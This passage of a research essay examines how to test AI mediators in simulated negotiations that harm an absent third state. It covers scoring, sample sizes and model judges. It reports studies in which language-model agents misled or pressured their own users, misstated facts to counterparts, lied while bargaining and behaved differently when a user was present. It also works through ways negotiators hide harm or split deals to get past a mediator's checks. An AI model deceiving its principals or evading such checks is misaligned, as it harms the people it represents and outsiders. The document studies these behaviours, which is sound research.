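The human figures Andric cites vary widely, so the check rejects only results close to 0% or 100%. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, people reject about 16% of offers. In American negotiated rulemaking, where an agency works out a regulation with the affected parties, only about a third of proceedings reach full consensus. The models without notes fail the check because they never agree. Gemini with notes also fails because its compromise rate was probably at least 82%.

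Rejecting a simulation for agreeing too often is riskier than Andric suggests. Schwaninger's real students in Vienna would have failed the same check, because the lower end of their agreement rate is about 96%. They had a strong incentive to agree, since they got nothing if they didn't. The human agreement rate used for comparison should come from people playing the same game, or at least one where players lose about as much by failing to agree.

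Models can also reach agreement at an acceptable rate while making bad deals. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of 162 negotiations between models over supply contracts ended in agreement, a rate that commercial partners might well match. But the models accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time.

### What a wrong agreement rate does to the policies

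Suppose real governments in the reservoir game would conclude the harmful deal unaided half of the time. C then loses 45 points on average if the mediator refuses to help, compared with 25 if the governments accept a redesign. If simulated governments agree as rarely as Andric's models did, C loses only about 0.3 points after a refusal, so refusing looks clearly best. If they don't agree even with the mediator's help, silent assistance looks harmless too, and the game shows no difference between refusing and assisting.

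Simulated principals who always agree cause the opposite error. They make the mediator's refusal look pointless, because they sign the harmful deal anyway, and they make redesigning the deal look too easy, because they accept any change. The over-willing models in the scorable games would also make redesign look too easy.

Experimenters can look for both problems before they compare policies, starting with runs of the principals without a mediator. If 35 runs all end the same way, the lower end of the interval for how often that outcome occurs is above 90%, and the experimenter needs a good reason to believe that people would do the same.

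The principals should also face a version in which no deal gives both of them more than they would get by walking away. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a test like this to screen models for a negotiation benchmark, and kept only those that reliably walked away. The experimenter can then offer A a series of milder deals worth, say, 40, 48 and 65 points. To be believable, A should reject the first, may haggle over the second and should usually accept the third.

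A recorded move may not be the model's own, because Andric's software enters "oppose" whenever it can't read a reply. In one batch, every request to GPT-5.2 failed, and the runs would have looked just like fifteen more failures to agree, so Andric discarded the batch and ran it again. Andric also recounted the remaining data with every unreadable move changed to a concession, and at most 3 of the 15 runs in any main reasoning setup became agreements.

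If a simulation fails these checks, adjusting the instructions until the agreement rate looks right is risky, because agents can agree at the right rate for the wrong reasons. It is safer to compare the policies under two setups, such as agents with and without notes, and to trust a ranking only if it holds in both.

### When the ministry is listening

Diplomats report to their governments as they negotiate, but most simulated negotiators get one set of instructions and can't consult the party they represent. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested whether this matters, using 11,200 runs of seven two-party games with eight models. In one condition, the agent received its user's preferences in writing. In another, a second language model played the user. The agent could consult this simulated user privately and needed its approval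 for the final deal.

Parties with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. Their agents conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per game instead of 2.9. The gains came mostly from simple games such as splitting a sum of money. In the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, which most resemble a treaty with many clauses, earnings didn't change significantly.

The agents also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand more often with a user (17.4% of runs) than without one (2.9%). One user had described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

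That habit could mislead a mediator. Suppose A's ministry would accept any deal worth at least 46 points, but its agent insists on 66. The mediator would then wrongly conclude that no acceptable deal keeps C's loss within the harm cap, and stop trying to redesign the deal.

Misconduct towards the other party roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs. Much of it involved misstating facts about the negotiation, such as claiming that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen from $10,800 to $11,000. The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs, with rates ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct earned the agents more.

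Part of the effect comes from the user's presence alone. When the user only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but misconduct towards the other party stayed at 3.7%. Adding a passive ministry to a simulation can therefore change how the agent behaves. The two main conditions also differ in how the agent learns what its user wants, because it has to ask when a user is present. The users were also models, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave with a real official.

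### Models and people on the same task

*PieArena* includes one of the better direct comparisons, in which students and models negotiated cases from MBA negotiation courses. In a job-offer case with several issues, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the greatest possible joint gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75%. An experimenter's choice of model could thus make the principals better or worse than people at finding trades. If GPT-5 played both principals, a mediator could add little to the joint gain.

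When students faced GPT-5 in a price negotiation, GPT-5 took 60% of the gain. In a hiring case with several issues, the students took 54%, a lead that chance could explain. Across models, 79% to 96.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, which is close to the 92% to 93% in the sessions between students and GPT-5. The models differed much more in honesty. Language models acting as judges found that Grok 4 lied in about 11% of negotiations and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40%.

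The paper calls these scenarios realistic but makes no claim about diplomacy. It notes that every case has two parties and fixed payoffs, and that all the students came from one business school.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closer to relations between states. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's imports over five years, and software then calculates the deals' effects on their economies. The game has a built-in externality, because when a country promises one supplier a larger share of its imports, the other suppliers' shares shrink in proportion. Suppose three suppliers have 20%, 50% and 30% of a market. If the first negotiates its share up to 60%, the others fall to 25% and 15%, even though they took no part in the negotiation.

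TradeWar could show how much outsiders lose from each deal, but the published results give only average scores for each type of agent. A model with ordinary instructions had an agreement rate of 75% but an economic score of 57 out of 100. An agent that learned from the results of earlier deals had an economic score of 69. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Kong and colleagues say the game isn't meant to model real diplomacy or estimate economic welfare.

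Models and people can also behave differently but get similar results. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of models. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and models 62%. But people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and turned down more offers than the models did. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, and the other models accepted. If models like these stood in for the principals, they would probably accept a redesigned treaty that people would reject as unfair. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures are of limited use now.

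*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same game, in which 243 people had help from a model that bargained better than people. The model's proposals created more joint gain than the participants' own. But when the model only gave advice, people changed, overrode or ignored it, and the groups did not gain significantly. They did gain when participants could let the model trade for them. Simulated principals who follow a mediator's advice faithfully will therefore make redesign look more effective than it would be with people.

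*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of models with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Most of the models are several years old, and few of the studies' summaries include the size of the differences.

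Training models to be assistants seems to be part of the cause. A base model has learned only to predict text, and further training makes it helpful and polite. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base models and their finished versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other games. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the finished model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and finished models also did better in the first round of the longer games. The researchers suggest that finished models predict what people approve of, and so miss the retaliation and reciprocity that build up over time, both of which are common in long treaty talks.

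Telling a model to think like a selfish or emotional person did not close the gap. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) likewise reports that giving models details about a participant didn't help them predict that individual. It also reports that the gap between base and post-trained models is widening in newer generations. A brief that opens with "you are the foreign minister" may therefore add less realism than it appears to.

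Andric points out that base models are hard to use as negotiators because they rarely keep to the required format. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to imitate people, and these models came close to real users on one measure of how people react. It is not known whether this result would carry over to simulated ministries.

### Whether models overlook an absent party

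Zhang's students could see the outsiders' exact scores and still neglected them. Whether models do the same matters a great deal for testing mediator policies, but no published study appears to have given people and models the same negotiation with an absent party.

The nearest evidence comes from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three models each represented a group, and one of them chose the single plan on which all three voted. GPT-4.1 agents played twelve games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two message conditions. When a majority decided, the agents passed 15 of 24 proposals, and all 15 left one group worse off than no deal. When every group had a veto, only two proposals passed, and both helped all three groups.

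A Qwen model played another 60 games with a veto, in which two of the four available plans would have benefited all three groups. The proposer chose one of those two plans only 6 times, when about 30 would be expected by chance. In one game, the proposer picked a plan worth 77 points to its own group and 33 to another, whose representative vetoed it. The proposer's group got 41 points, but would have got 57 from a plan that benefited everyone. When Ali added a number showing how many groups each plan would benefit, the proposer picked a plan that would benefit everyone in 31 games.

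This looks a little like the students' neglect, and it suggests that a simple disclosure can change what models propose. But the losing group was present and could block the plan, so the proposer had a selfish reason to pay attention to the number. Ali had also told each model to get the best payoff for its own group. A model that exploited a group that couldn't block the deal was therefore following its instructions, so we can't tell from the majority votes whether models would neglect others without being told to pursue their own group's payoff. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the share of layouts in which an assistant reduced a bystander's control ranged from 27% to 96%, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities. That experiment involved no negotiation, but it also suggests that much of the neglect may come from the goal the experimenter sets.

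Ali's game would be a proper test if the experimenter took away the losing group's vote and its chance to speak, then showed the proposer the same number. If models still chose fairer plans and people in the same position didn't, a simulation would make the policy of telling only the principals about the harm look better than it is.

Models could also play the trading-post game and the Vienna game, for which human results already exist. Models that are fairer than people in ordinary games might give the outsider in the Vienna game an equal share almost every time, which would make silent assistance look much less harmful than it is.

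The result will depend on what the experimenter writes about the outsider in the brief. An experimenter who lists only State A's interests is in effect telling the model to ignore C, while one who includes good relations with C is roughly deciding in advance how much A cares about C. Running both versions would show how much of the principals' concern for C comes from the model and how much from the brief.

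## Scoring the mediator

Once the simulated principals behave plausibly, the experimenter has to decide what counts as good mediation. Several research groups have built tests for language-model mediators, and nearly all these tests score a mediator higher for bringing the parties closer together, even when that harms someone else.

### What existing tests measure

Early tests looked at single messages. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and had GPT-4o and human annotators each write the mediator's next message. Raters who didn't know who had written each message judged GPT-4o's at least as good as the human one in 84% of cases. But neither the annotators nor the raters had experience of mediation, and the disputes ended with that message, so nobody could tell whether it would have helped.

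*ProMediate* tests whole conversations, using six teaching cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In its main example, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties, and the mediator decides at each turn whether to speak. GPT-4.1 then infers the speaker's position on each topic a message mentions, and rates how much each pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1. The main score, consensus change, is the average agreement in the last ten turns minus the average in the first ten.

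The test compares a generic mediator, which has simple instructions, with a "socially intelligent" one, which first looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. In the hard setting, where the parties compete, consensus rose by 10.65 percentage points with the social mediator, 7.01 with the generic one and 6.83 with none. When the parties preferred to avoid conflict, consensus rose less with either mediator (13.25 and 14.31 points) than with none (17.49). Each figure averages 30 conversations, and the published results include no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

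Three computer science students reviewed the positions GPT-4.1 had extracted and accepted 83.5% of them. When the students picked which of two excerpts showed more agreement, their choice matched the model's scores 91% of the time.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, found a weakness in this method. A judge that rates every topic at every turn also rates topics that nobody is discussing, and its errors carry over to later turns. Their own judge changes a topic's score only when someone discusses it. Two experts' ratings of 1,844 excerpts correlated at 0.82 with the new judge's scores, but only at 0.37 with those of ProMediate's judge and 0.33 with those of a human non-expert. These results are compatible with the students' 91%, because it is easier to say which of two excerpts shows more agreement than to give each one the right score.

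SoCRATES has 40 scenarios based on real conflicts, five in each of eight domains, including health care, business and international disputes. Every mediated run has a matching run without a mediator, and the main score is

consensus gain = 100 × (*S*ₘ − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀),

where *S*ₘ and *S*₀ are the final levels of agreement, from 0 to 1, with and without the mediator. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4, so it closed about a third of the gap that the parties left on their own. The worst averaged 15.7. All eight are small or open-weight models, and much stronger ones now exist.

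*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the third large test, AgentMediation, which is built from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Mediation succeeds if every disputant accepts the final solution. The test also measures the parties' satisfaction, their consensus and the risk that the dispute goes to court. When all the parties were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded and consensus was high, but satisfaction was only 53 out of 100, compared with 59 for parties who sought compromises. Some accommodating parties had apparently agreed to terms they disliked.

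Legal experts checked the model's ratings on 50 cases for each measure. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk of going to court, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with one another no better on satisfaction (0.34), so the model's low score there is partly because satisfaction is hard to judge from a transcript.

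### Full marks for a harmful deal

None of these tests has a main measure that covers anyone outside the talks. Even the court-risk rating concerns the parties' own dispute. The same is true of *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses 972 Chinese mediation cases and measures how far each party's attitude shifts during the talks.

Experiments with human participants have the same gap. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a buyer and a seller who have posted negative reviews of each other can agree to delete them, and each gains points when the other's review is deleted. Future customers may lose a useful warning, but nobody loses points for this. The human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties settled, so refusing to help with a deal would have cost them money.

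*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo et al., 2026) tests an AI facilitator that helps groups of three people, A, B and C, divide real money. All three could share $10, but A and B could share $9 if they left out C. One of the study's success measures is whether the group agrees on a coalition, so a deal that gives C nothing counts the same as one that includes everybody. C can argue and so isn't quite an outsider, but the measure would work the same way if C were absent.

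The next table applies SoCRATES's consensus gain to the reservoir game. The agreement levels are invented, including the 0.4 that the talks would reach without a mediator. The losses are those of the downstream state.

| What the mediator does | Final agreement level | Consensus gain | Outsider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers the most harmful deal | 0.9 | 83 | 90 |
| Redesigns the deal | 0.8 | 67 | 25 |
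| Refuses, and the talks collapse | 0.3 | −17 | 0 |

The most harmful mediator gets the best score. A mediator that warns the principals could also lose points. SoCRATES rates each message by how much agreement has risen five turns later, and a warning may start an argument. In ProMediate, agreement often fell right after messages that the judge rated highly. ProMediate suggests that good mediation sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open.

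This matters more if developers train mediators on such scores, as Wei and colleagues did using a model's ratings as the reward. Such training would discourage a mediator from mentioning outsiders whenever doing so slowed the talks.

SoCRATES's choice of scenarios would cause another problem. Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that ended in impasse in all three trial runs without a mediator, so that a mediator gets credit only for conflicts that would not have resolved themselves. In a test with an outsider, that filter would remove most cases in which the principals reach the harmful deal without help, so refusing to help would look almost perfectly effective at preventing it.

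### Measures for a policy test

In a scorable game, software can calculate nearly everything the experimenter needs from the score sheets. Suppose a policy is tested in *n* runs. In run *k*, the principals end with scores *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ, and the outsider's actual loss is *H*ₖ, which is zero if there is no deal. *D*ₖ is the loss the outsider would suffer under the draft being discussed when the mediator decides what to do. As before, *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the no-deal values and *h* is the harm cap.

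| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | runs that end in a deal ÷ *n* |
| Principals' joint gain | average of (*a*ₖ − *a*₀) + (*b*ₖ − *b*₀) |
| Added outsider loss | average *H*ₖ under the policy − average *H*ₖ without a mediator |
| Harmful-deal rate | runs with *H*ₖ > *h* ÷ *n* |
| Wrongful refusals | refusals when *D*ₖ ≤ *h* ÷ all runs with *D*ₖ ≤ *h* |
| Missed harms | runs where the mediator does nothing about *D*ₖ > *h* ÷ all runs with *D*ₖ > *h* |
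| Disclosure error | square root of the average of (stated loss − *D*ₖ)² |

For the refusal policy, the experimenter should split the agreement rate into deals reached with the mediator's help and deals reached after it withdrew. The experimenter should also check that both principals have agreed to the same thing. Liu and colleagues had each coalition member record the split privately, and paid nobody if the records differed. With one of their facilitators, 23% of the groups that had agreed on a coalition claimed shares that didn't add up to the money available.

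The harmful-deal rate is the number of harmful deals divided by the number of runs, rather than by the number of deals. Suppose the principals would make a harmful deal in all 100 runs, and the mediator's refusal prevents 70 of them. The 30 remaining deals are all harmful, so dividing by deals would give a rate of 100% and make a useful policy look worthless.

A mediator that refuses every deal never misses a harmful one, so the test also needs scenarios in which the deal does little or no harm. These let the experimenter measure wrongful refusals and the equivalent errors of other policies, such as needless warnings and redesigns.

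The disclosure error works like the measure in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. That paper compared estimates of a negotiator's preferences with the real ones, and its AI system's error was 36% lower than that of professional human mediators. Because the formula squares each error, a few large errors count for more than many small ones. The experimenter should also record the direction of the errors. A mediator that tells the principals the outsider will lose 200 points, when the true figure is 90, may frighten them into a deal that harms the outsider less. The outsider's result would then look excellent, although the mediator had misled the principals.

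### Why the measures should stay separate

The invented results below use the reservoir game's scores and its harm cap of 30. They assume that the principals sign the harmful deal in 60% of runs without a mediator, 90% under silent assistance and 30% after a refusal. Under redesign, the principals sign the milder deal in 70% of runs and the harmful one in 20%.

| Policy | Agreement rate | Principals' joint gain | Outsider's average loss | Added outsider loss | Harmful-deal rate |
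|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 60% | 38.4 | 54 | – | 60% |
| Silent assistance | 90% | 57.6 | 81 | +27 | 90% |
| Refuse | 30% | 19.2 | 27 | −27 | 30% |
| Redesign | 90% | 41.5 | 35.5 | −18.5 | 20% |

An experimenter who wanted a single score could subtract the outsider's loss, multiplied by a weight, from the principals' joint gain. The weight represents how much a loss to the outsider matters compared with a gain to the principals. Silent assistance scores highest when the weight is below about 0.35, redesign when it is between that and about 2.6, and refusal when it is higher. Choosing the weight is an ethical judgement, and the downstream country will choose differently from the upstream ones. If the measures are reported separately, readers can apply their own weights.

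Even the two measures of harm rank redesign and refusal differently here. Redesign leads to fewer harmful deals than refusal but a larger average loss, because the outsider still loses 25 points under the milder deal. The number of harmful deals might matter more to a government that fears a catastrophe, and the average loss to one that expects many such treaties.

Studies of ordinary negotiation already report several outcomes separately. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures whether a deal closes, how many rounds it takes, and what share of the possible gain the parties achieve, with and without losses from delay. The agreement rate is especially misleading by itself. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, almost every negotiation ended in a contract, but in one highly unpredictable environment only 3 of 9 model pairings benefited both sides.

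### Telling a mediator what to do, or watching what it does

An experimenter can instruct a mediator to refuse harmful deals, to measure the effects of that policy, or can give it an ordinary brief, to see how that particular model tends to behave. A foreign ministry would want the second kind of result before relying on the model.

The second kind of test can't answer the first question. If a mediator with an ordinary brief refuses only when a deal is appalling, outsiders will probably do worse in the runs where it refuses than in the others, even if every refusal helped them. To find out what refusing achieves, the experimenter has to assign refusals at random.

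The wording of an ordinary brief matters for the mediator as it does for the principals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* instructed mediators to help both sides reach agreement. A fairer test would add a second version that instructs the mediator to assist the talks without naming agreement as the goal. Both versions should include facts about the outsider among the background papers, without drawing attention to them. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave unusually well.

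A mediator may not follow the policy an experimenter gives it. Liu and colleagues had a model write 53 rules for facilitators, including one about checking the arithmetic of a deal. The facilitator rarely applied that rule. The shares fell short of the total in 8.7% of agreements, compared with 2.3% with facilitators that followed expert-written instructions.

Software can enforce part of a policy, for instance by blocking all messages from a mediator that has refused. For the rest, someone has to read a sample of transcripts and check, for example, that the silent assistant did not hint at anything about the outsider. *PieArena*, by Zhu and colleagues, reports how well models follow instructions separately from how much they earn, and a policy test should do the same.

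Runs in which the mediator broke its policy should stay in the main comparison. If a mediator told to refuse gives in during the 20 runs where the principals want the deal most, excluding those runs removes the hardest cases and makes the policy look better than it is.

### How many runs

Negotiations differ so much that a policy can look good merely because it got easier ones. The experimenter can prevent this by starting every policy from the same saved game, as in the Balkan test. If the game is saved just before the mediator first acts, every policy also starts with the same arguments and grudges among the players. In runs without a mediator, a hidden model can mark the point where a mediator would first have acted. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* did something similar by having a model note where it would have spoken in disputes that had no mediator.

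Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. If a score such as the outsider's loss has variance *σ*² under both policies, and the correlation between paired runs is *ρ*, the difference within a pair has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 0.5, the experiment needs half as many runs as it would without pairing.

For the harmful-deal rate, a cautious plan ignores this saving. To detect a change from a rate of *p*₁ to a rate of *p*₂, each policy needs about

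*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the test's power). For a fall from 60% to 40%, the top of the fraction is (1.386 + 0.582)², or about 3.87. Dividing by 0.04 gives 97 runs per policy. A fall from 60% to 50% would need nearly 390.

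Published experiments are often much smaller. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 47.3% of disputes ended without agreement when an AI mediated, compared with 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.53). Detecting a real gap as large as the one between the AI and human mediators would take about 340 disputes per group.

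Each of the five comparisons between a policy and the no-mediator baseline could produce a false positive by chance. Requiring a 1% significance level for each comparison is a simple remedy, but it raises the number of runs from 97 to about 145. After Liu and colleagues made a correction of this kind, the rise in arithmetic errors was no longer statistically significant.

When a single model plays all the principals, the results describe only that model, however many runs there are. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in ProMediate, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played them in SoCRATES. Chen and colleagues did repeat their key experiments with a second model and found similar trends. A policy test should use several models as principals and report the results for each separately, since a redesign that works with one model may fail with another.

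The number of scenarios matters for the same reason. Suppose each policy gets ten runs on each of about ten scenarios, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 97 runs provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. Pairing removes some of this problem, but not the part that arises when a policy works in some scenarios and fails in others. New scenarios are therefore usually a better use of money than more repeats.

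### Model judges and point scores

In richer simulations without a points table, the experimenter may need a language model to judge the results. Such models are cheap to run and their judgments are often reasonable, but they can make mistakes that are hard to notice.

Scores sometimes hardly distinguish between mediators. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score twelve others as mediators in hostile Reddit threads. All twelve averaged between 7.81 and 8.41 out of 10, and GPT-5 tied with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Perhaps the task was easy, but the judge was also a small model and may have missed real differences.

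A judge's reliability can also vary from one question to another. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear. A judge that passes a check on consensus may therefore be poor at spotting harm to an outsider. Its ratings of harm need a separate check by experts who don't know which policy produced each transcript.

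A faulty judge does more damage when developers optimise against it. Liu and colleagues' first judge agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.29). When they used it to improve their facilitator, the facilitator acquired a rule that no annotator had endorsed, which was to speak each time a fixed number of messages had passed. Kappa rose to 0.70 after they rewrote the judge's instructions to make it first identify the state of the conversation, such as stalled or productive.

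A judge's mistakes increase the number of runs an experiment needs, even when they are equally common under every policy. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful deals and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. If a policy cuts the true rate of harmful deals from 60% to 40%, the measured rate will fall from 52% to 38%, and the experiment will need almost 200 runs per policy instead of 97. If the judge makes different mistakes under different policies, more runs won't help. For instance, a redesigned treaty might include a paragraph expressing concern for the neighbours' welfare, which could lead the judge to miss that the treaty gives them no water.

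Point scores avoid these errors if software can tell exactly what the principals signed. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents make binding offers in a fixed format, separate from their ordinary messages, so software can calculate every payoff without a person or a model having to interpret the conversation. The scores still depend on the quality of the score sheet, and they will miss any loss to an outsider that the experimenter forgot to include.

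When the principals write a treaty in ordinary language, the experimenter can combine the two methods. The judge answers narrow questions about the text, such as how many years the filling takes and whether the treaty requires any release in a drought. Software then looks up the outsider's loss in a table that the experimenter wrote before the talks began. People can check these answers quickly, but they can't quickly check a general rating of how harmful a treaty is.

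## How negotiators adapt to a known policy

So far, each test has assigned the principals a mediator and measured one negotiation. Governments would choose their own mediator, and after a few treaties they would know how it treats outsiders. A ministry that expects the mediator to stop work on deals that harm outsiders has a reason to leave the harm out of its papers or find another mediator. Testing a single negotiation can't measure either response.

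Adaptation could cancel the protection that a policy gives outsiders. If a mediator refuses every harmful deal it sees, but principals with harmful plans stop coming to it, outsiders are no safer. Adaptation can also help outsiders, since principals who know that the mediator will redesign a harsh draft might bring a milder one. Only silent assistance gives principals no reason to change their behaviour.

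### A test in two stages

In the first stage, the principals read a short description of each available mediator, including what it does about harm to outsiders. They keep the default mediator unless both agree to use another or to negotiate without one. If they give up the default, each loses a fixed number of points, which represents delay, unfamiliar software and awkward questions from allies. Each principal also has a file of facts about the outsider, such as how much farmland State C irrigates from the river, and decides which facts to show the mediator. In the second stage, they negotiate as before.

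The experimenter assigns the default policy at random. Other pairs get the same mediators without a choice and without knowing the policy, so the difference between the two groups shows how much adaptation matters. The same principals should also play several games in a row, because they may have to experience a refusal before they plan around one.

The results have to include the pairs that left. Suppose 100 pairs start with a mediator that refuses harmful deals, and the 50 that want such a deal all leave and sign one without the mediator. The other 50 sign harmless deals, so results that count only those pairs would show no harmful deals, even though the mediator protected nobody.

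Letting players choose their own rules is an established method. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose to move to groups that could punish free-riders, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives language models a similar choice. Tewolde and colleagues let players hand their decisions to a mediator with a public rule, and at least one proposed mediator usually won every player's approval. When they also simulated users gradually moving to the models that earned the most, the average payoff with a mediator rose from 0.70 to 1.00, the level of full cooperation.

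In all of these games, the rules protect the players who choose them. A and B would instead be choosing a rule that protects C and leaves them worse off.

### Hiding the harm, dividing the deal and going alone

With a harm cap of 30, A and B can get the most harmful reservoir deal past the mediator if they hide two thirds of C's loss of 90. This is hard if both know the same facts, because either can expose the other by telling the truth. It is much easier if only A has the river measurements. The test should therefore vary who knows what, and whether the mediator has its own source of information. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which both agents had full information and one challenged the other's claim that a trade was fair.

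Language models tend to mislead when they know more than the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In some games, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they mostly misled the other side without lying outright.

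It didn't help them. The informed side got less than half of the gain with every model. Training a small model further on profit got it better deals and made it less honest. But hiding a price limit from a rival is normal bargaining, and models may be more open with a mediator who works for them.

A principal can also lie about itself. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented claims about their alternatives to a deal, GPT-o4-mini most of all. If A claims a no-deal value of 66 instead of 46, no acceptable deal appears to fit the cap, and the mediator has to use its fallback. If the fallback is to refuse to help, the lie backfires unless A and B can reach a deal on their own. If the fallback is to propose the mildest deal that both seem willing to accept, the mediator suggests filling the reservoir in five years with no drought release. A then gains 5 points from its lie,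 B gains 2, and C's loss doubles to 50.

A mediator that checks each agreement separately can miss the total harm, as with the binding steps in the reservoir game, and principals who know this can divide the deal on purpose. Suppose the reservoir could also fill in four years, in which case C would lose 40. A and B first agree on five years, and C loses 20. They later shorten this to four years and then to three, and C loses another 20 each time. In a separate agreement, they rule out drought releases, and C loses another 30. Each of the four agreements is within the cap, but C loses 90 in total.

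A running total prevents this only if the same mediator sees all four agreements. If A and B use a different mediator each time, no mediator sees a loss above 30. The test should let the principals decide how many sessions to hold and whether to return to the same mediator.

Negotiators can also do without a mediator, and they lose little by doing so if the mediator would refuse anyway. If it would redesign the deal, A would give up a certain 65 points for a chance at 80, and B a certain 62 for a chance at 70. On average, A does better alone if their chance of reaching the harmful deal unaided is above 56%, but B does only if it is above 73%. Some of the models in the scorable games agreed often enough for both to do better alone.

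### When switching pays

Suppose instead that another mediator, just as capable, offers silent assistance. A and B can then have the most harmful deal for certain, and what they gain by leaving depends on the policy they leave behind:

| Default mediator's policy | A's gain from leaving | B's gain from leaving | C's loss if they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign, cap of 50 | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Redesign, cap of 30 | 15 | 8 | 25 |
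| Redesign, cap of 20 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Refuse, unaided agreement rate of one half | 17 | 15 | 45 |
| Refuse, no unaided agreement | 34 | 30 | 0 |

Switching needs both principals' consent, and B always gains less from it, so the decision rests with B. With a cap of 30, the pair stays with the redesigning mediator if the switching cost is above 8 points. If the mediator's refusal would end the talks, the cost must exceed 30 to keep the pair. At a cost of 20, for example, the pair stays with a mediator that redesigns the deal, and C loses 25, but leaves one that refuses, and C loses 90.

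Lowering the cap from 30 to 20 spares C only 5 points if the principals stay, but it triples B's gain from leaving. If the mediator warns C instead, the principals have no reason to leave when C has no leverage. When C has leverage of 20 points, they gain as much by leaving as they would under redesign with a cap of 30, provided C wouldn't otherwise learn of the deal.

Nobody knows how much real governments would lose by switching mediators, but the scores give a break-even point between refusal and redesign. Each pair that stays with the redesigning mediator saves C 65 points, and each pair that stays with the refusing one saves C 90. Refusal therefore protects C better only if the refusing mediator keeps more than 72% as many pairs as the redesigning one. If the loss from switching were spread evenly across pairs between 0 and 40 points, the redesigning mediator would keep 80% of pairs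 and the refusing one 25%. C would then lose 38 points on average under redesign and 67.5 under refusal.

These figures assume that A and B know in advance which deals they could get, face the same switching cost, care nothing about C, and cannot compensate each other for switching. If A could give B some extra electricity, they would leave the redesigning mediator at any switching cost below 11.5 points each, half their combined gain of 23. If either principal could dismiss the mediator alone, A's larger gain would set the threshold, and keeping the mediator in place would require a switching cost above 15 points under redesign or 34 under refusal.

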